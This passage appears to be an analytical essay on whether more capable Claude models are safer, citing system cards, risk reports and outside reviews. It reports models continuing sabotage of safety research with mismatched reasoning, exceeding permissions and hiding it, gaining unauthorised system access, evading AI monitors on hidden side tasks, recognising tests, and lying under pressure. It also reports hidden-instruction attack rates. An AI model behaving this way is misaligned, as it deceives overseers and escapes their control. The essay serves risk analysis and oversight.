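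That model was Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic kept it off general sale, largely because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and offered it to selected organisations that maintain important systems. Much of the evidence on both sides comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, which reports its test results.

### Refusals and destructive actions

The table compares Mythos Preview with Claude Opus 4.6, the company's best model until then. The third row covers attacks in which somebody hides instructions in a web page or other material that the model reads while operating a computer.

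| Test | Opus 4.6 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious coding requests refused | 83.3% | 96.7% |
| Malicious requests refused while operating a computer | 87.1% | 93.8% |
| Attacks by hidden instructions that worked at least once in 200 tries | 78.6% | 21.4% |
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm handled well throughout | 64% | 94% |
| Difficult but harmless requests wrongly refused | 0.04% | 0.02% |

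Opus 4.6 failed to refuse about 17% of the malicious coding requests and Mythos Preview about 3%. By the break-even formula, malicious users would have to make five times as many requests to cancel that gain. The gap in the second row could be due to chance. On a harder set of harmful written requests, the two models did equally well, each replying harmlessly about 99% of the time.

Anthropic also tested whether Mythos Preview would cause damage that nobody had asked for. In one simulation, the model was partway through a difficult task, under time pressure and with no person to consult, and the quickest way to finish would disrupt other people's work. It took a destructive action 0.3% of the time, less often than any earlier Claude model. It gave up too early in another 0.5% of cases, so inaction doesn't explain the low rate of destructive actions.

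Greater capability might well reduce accidental damage. A model that reads a file before editing it and tests a command harmlessly before running it will destroy less by accident, and Mythos Preview did both consistently. Anthropic credits the improvement partly to changes in training and partly to the stronger model's "increased capacity for discernment", but doesn't say how much each contributed.

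### Exceptions to the pattern

Mythos Preview did worse than its predecessors in a test of whether models would continue sabotaging AI safety research. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates AI models, gave each model research in which sabotage was already under way. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, compared with 3% for Opus 4.6. In 65% of the cases where it continued, its written reasoning did not match its actions, compared with 5% for Opus 4.6. Neither model started any sabotage unprompted, and models may seldom encounter sabotage already under way in real work.

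Later Claude models do not show steady improvement in behaviour either. According to Anthropic, Claude Mythos 5, released in June 2026, showed about as much misaligned behaviour as the earlier Opus 4.8. The Anthropic *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one September model with different safeguards, reports a score of 162.0 for Mythos 5.1 on the company's capability index, which combines many benchmarks, compared with 160.7 for Opus 5 and 159.5 for Mythos 5. But Opus 5 behaved slightly better than Mythos 5.1 in the company's automated behaviour audit.

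The index scores are so close that their order could be due to chance. The comparison does show that two models of about equal ability can behave differently, so capability alone does not determine how safe a model is.

Mythos 5.1 also gave poor replies to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. When it had to answer factual questions from memory, it declined less often than Mythos 5, so it gave more right answers and more wrong ones.

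OpenAI had reported a similar result in its 2025 system card for o3, a model that works through a problem in steps before answering. On questions about people, o3 was right 59% of the time and gave a false answer 33% of the time, compared with 47% and 16% for its predecessor, o1. Users who check every answer therefore gain from o3, though it would mislead those who trust every answer about twice as often as o1.

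To compare an early version of Mythos Preview with other companies' models, Anthropic ran it through Petri, its public tool for testing any developer's models. It ranked at or near the top on every measure of safety. Models from three companies did the scoring, which makes it less likely that the result came from Claude favouring another Claude model.

### The mountain guide

In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic used a comparison with mountain guides to explain how its best-aligned model could also be its riskiest. A careful, experienced guide may put clients in more danger than a careless novice, because people hire the experienced guide for harder climbs and follow them to more remote places. The added difficulty and remoteness "can more than cancel out an increase in caution".

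The company gave three reasons why capability adds risk:

1. When a more capable model does act against its users' wishes, it can do more damage, particularly if it is good at breaking into computer systems.
2. Its way of doing a task is often less intuitive, so an ordinary user finds it harder to check.
3. People can usually trust it to work alone, so they give it more access and supervise it less.

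Harm per use, h, can be split into three parts to show how these reasons work:

h = p × u × s

Here p is the chance that the model does something unwanted in a task, u is the chance that nobody stops it in time, and s is the damage that follows. Tests of a model's behaviour mostly measure p. Suppose a new model halves p, but people check its work less, which raises u from 20% to 30%, and its wider access doubles s. Harm per task is then 0.5 × 1.5 × 2 = 1.5 times what it was. Total harm rises further if people also give the model more tasks.

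Anthropic's staff found the new model more reliable than earlier ones, used it widely, and often gave it more access with less frequent supervision. Drivers likewise pay less attention when software steers, and officers may check a target less carefully when software has already marked it.

During this internal use, the company saw a few dozen significant incidents. In most of them the model went beyond what the user wanted, or beyond its permissions, to finish a task. In rare cases it also hid what it had done. Nearly all the incidents, and all the severe ones, involved early versions of the model. The company wrote that incidents had become more frequent mostly because people were using the model for more things, and to a lesser extent because the early versions behaved somewhat worse. The main explanation is therefore a rise in N in H = N × h, but the card includes no count of tasks, so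 outsiders can't check how much each cause contributed.

Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, reject the comparison in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. They argue that it treats software as a person and risk as something a client freely accepts from an expert. They instead compare the public to passengers on an aircraft, and AI to the engine and, to some extent, the plane itself.

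The two writers are right about consent. A climber chooses the mountain, but someone whose hospital or bank relies on an AI model may not even know about it. Their objection doesn't refute Anthropic's arithmetic, though, and they accept that the risk rose. The comparison with aircraft is in some ways hopeful, since annual deaths on airliners have fallen since the early 1970s while passenger numbers have grown about tenfold. Better engines were only part of the reason. Regulators also certify aircraft before they fly, and investigators publish the causes of crashes. The two writers want something similar for AI: staged release, live monitoring, incident handling, and permission that developers must renew.

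### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic regularly rates the risk that its models, acting against its intentions, will contribute substantially to a catastrophe. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) contains the first of these ratings.

| Date | Models | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Those in use that summer | Very low, but not fully negligible |
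| February 2026 | Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Mythos 5 | Very low |
| August 2026 | Mythos 5 and an unreleased model | Low |
| September 2026 | Mythos 5.1 | Low |

The February rating is in Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6. In June, the summary of Anthropic's system card gave the rating as "low", and the company corrected it to "very low" two weeks later to match the body of the document. The rating rose to "low" in August.

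Anthropic raised the rating in August because of two disclosures, not a worse test score. On 30 July the company disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Five days later the UK AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during the institute's tests. The September card explains that these disclosures had made Anthropic less certain, although it thought its arguments probably still supported a lower rating.

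These incidents are weak evidence about the risk to an ordinary customer, because the evaluations tested hacking skill and the evaluators had deliberately switched off the safeguards against hacking. They better illustrate how much a developer can miss. Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts for such cases, and later found a fourth incident in a set that the search had overlooked. It dated from January, seven months earlier, and involved an early version of Opus 4.6, the model that the company rated in February.

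METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, had already examined Anthropic's February report on a related risk, that its models could cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion that this risk was very low, and criticised its analytical rigour. The conclusion could still be true, but a reader should probably give less weight to the difference between "very low" and "low" than to the incidents themselves.

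In its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published alongside Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it would probably rate the risk higher for a much more capable model that behaved just like Mythos Preview. Keeping its precautions at their present level would not be enough, so "we must accelerate our progress on risk mitigations".

In one Anthropic test, better monitoring roughly made up for a more capable model, though perhaps not quite. The test measures how often a model can complete a hidden side task without an AI monitor noticing. Mythos Preview went unnoticed in 15% of attempts against the monitor of its time. Mythos 5.1 faced a stronger monitor and went unnoticed in 14% or 22% of attempts, depending on whether it could reason at length first.

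A developer can also limit how many people use a model. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners and has no plans to release the unreleased model in the table, which appears to be stronger than Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

### How much work people hand over

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. If the total amount of work stayed the same, Claude led more than 26 times as much of it in August, so its mistakes per task would have had to fall by more than 96% to keep its total number of mistakes the same.

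Few published results come close to that. In the Mythos Preview card, the chance that a single hidden instruction takes over the model while it operates a computer fell about 40-fold, from 17.8% to 0.4%. Deceptive behaviour fell by more than half, a large improvement, but one that would offset only a little more than a doubling of use.

This calculation is only an illustration. The starting share is so close to zero that the multiple is nearly arbitrary. Claude's share grew 29-fold if it led 0.9% of the work in February, and 260-fold if it led 0.1%. The company's own models produced the ratings behind the estimate, and unless those ratings account for task size, leading a small task counts as much as leading a large one. Supervisors also catch some of the mistakes.

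The sum also leaves out the mistakes that people would have made. Suppose a company has 10,000 tasks and people get 4% of them wrong. In February an AI model does 100 tasks and gets 5% wrong, so people make 396 mistakes and the model makes 5, or 401 in all. By August the model does 2,600 tasks and gets 2% wrong, which is 52 mistakes, more than ten times as many as before. But people now do only 7,400 tasks and make 296 mistakes, so the total falls to 348.

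If the model's 2,500 additional tasks come on top of everything people were already doing, the total rises to 448. Whether delegation raises or lowers the number of mistakes therefore depends on how much of the work is new, which is the displacement condition again. In a research laboratory much of it probably is new, because laboratories always have more experiments to run than people to do them.

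Falling prices can also increase the total number of mistakes by letting firms use AI for more tasks. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. A firm that kept the same budget and standard of quality could therefore buy about 13 times as many tasks after a year. If it did, mistakes per task would have to fall by about 92% to keep the total from rising.

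Most buyers will not do exactly that, because some will keep the saving and others will pay for a better model instead of more work from an old one. Prices for the newest models fall much more slowly. In June, Anthropic's Mythos 5 cost $10 per million input tokens (short pieces of text) and $50 per million output tokens. Five months later its successor cost $8 and $40, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), so the same budget buys only a quarter more.

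### When the worst outcome is a catastrophe

An average doesn't show whether losses come from many small mistakes or one enormous one. Suppose an AI model does a million tasks a year and makes a $500 mistake in 2% of them, which adds up to $10 million. It also has a one in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 billion disaster, an expected loss of $1 million. A more capable model makes half as many small mistakes, but it has access to more systems, and its yearly chance of causing the disaster is one in 100.

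| | Small mistakes | Expected loss from disaster | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | $10 million | $1 million | $11 million |
| New model | $5 million | $10 million | $15 million |

The new model is more dangerous on balance, but in 99 years out of 100 recorded losses would be halved, so anyone judging by experience would conclude that the upgrade had worked. Expected cost may also understate the problem, because an insurer can spread a $1 billion loss over many years and customers, but nobody can do that with a disaster that kills millions of people.

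Tests can also miss rare failures. If a test of n sessions finds no serious failure, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. Anthropic's automated audit runs about 2,300 sessions per model, so even if it found none, there could be as many as one serious failure in about every 770 sessions.

The search of 141,000 transcripts found three incidents, or about one in 47,000. At that rate, an audit of 2,300 sessions would have had about a 5% chance of including one. Being fairly sure of including one would take around 60 times as many sessions. Audits do somewhat better in practice because the auditing software deliberately provokes bad behaviour. Anthropic also held a 24-hour review of Mythos Preview before letting staff use it widely, but the review missed the behaviour that later worried the company most. That behaviour appeared only in long sessions of real work, which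 the tests imitated poorly.

A low failure rate can still matter at scale. In the company's monitoring of its own staff's work, Mythos 5.1 got round a control or overstated what the user had authorised in fewer than 0.01% of replies. If a firm's models produced ten million replies a day, that could mean up to 1,000 such cases daily. Nearly all would be harmless, since the model was only trying to finish its task, but a few could occur where a mistake would do serious harm.

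Better judgement could still make a more capable model less likely to cause a catastrophe, as well as less likely to make small mistakes, and the severe incidents with Mythos Preview stopped after Anthropic changed its training. But tests can count only the small mistakes, and a fall in those is weak evidence of a fall in the large ones. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that a model's abilities and tendencies could change suddenly as models grow.

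### Safety tests that track capability

Some safety scores rise simply because models become more capable. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examined this across dozens of language models. It statistically combined each model's results on standard tests of ability, such as mathematics and general knowledge, into one capability score, then measured how closely results on each safety test correlated with that score.

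"Safetywashing", a 2024 paper, found that scores on many AI safety tests closely followed a model's general ability. More capable models scored better on tests of truthfulness, which check whether a model repeats common misconceptions, and on tests of everyday moral judgement. Scores for social bias and resistance to deliberate attacks did not show the same rise. More capable models were also more dangerous in one respect, because they had more knowledge that could help somebody make a weapon. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting an ordinary gain in capability as progress on safety.

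A score that rises with capability can still be useful to users. If a stronger model gives false medical advice less often, patients benefit, whatever the reason. But the score is a poor guide to whether a developer's safety work is succeeding, because a company could improve on every test in the first group without doing any safety research. It is also a poor guide to the risks that capability makes worse.

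MASK, a test published in 2025 by Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, measures honesty separately from accuracy. It first asks a model a question neutrally, then pressures it to give a different answer. Models are penalized for contradicting their own answers, but not for being wrong. Larger models were more accurate in this test but not more honest. Anthropic now reports MASK results in its system cards. Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than recent Claude models, more often following instructions to make false statements that seemed to do little harm.

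Greater capability can also distort a test by helping the model recognise it. Using tools that examine a model's internal workings, Anthropic found signs in about 29% of Mythos Preview's audit transcripts that the model was treating the situation as a possible test. For later models, it used a stricter measure, counting only transcripts in which that recognition seemed to affect a choice. On this measure, *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports 32% for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2, the newest. cheema criticises the company for saying almost nothing about how much this recognition changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

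Suppose a model never misbehaves when it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves no better than before. If recognition rises from 32% to 43% of transcripts, measured misbehaviour falls by about 16%, because the share of unrecognised tests drops from 68% to 57%. Even a rise from zero to 29% would reduce it by only 29%. So if 29% is about right for Mythos Preview, recognition alone cannot explain why its deceptive behaviour fell by more than half.

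That calculation assumes that models recognise all kinds of test equally often. Verma and Tkeshelashvili point out that Mythos Preview recognised tests most often in the scenarios that matter most for control, such as those about resisting shutdown. The true improvement in those scenarios could be much smaller than the measured one.

Better evidence would come from ordinary use, where there is no test for the model to recognise. Developers already monitor some of this use, and they could publish the numbers of serious incidents and tasks, sorted by how much access the model had and how closely a person was watching. Outsiders could then check whether incidents per task were falling, and whether they were falling fast enough to offset the growth in tasks.
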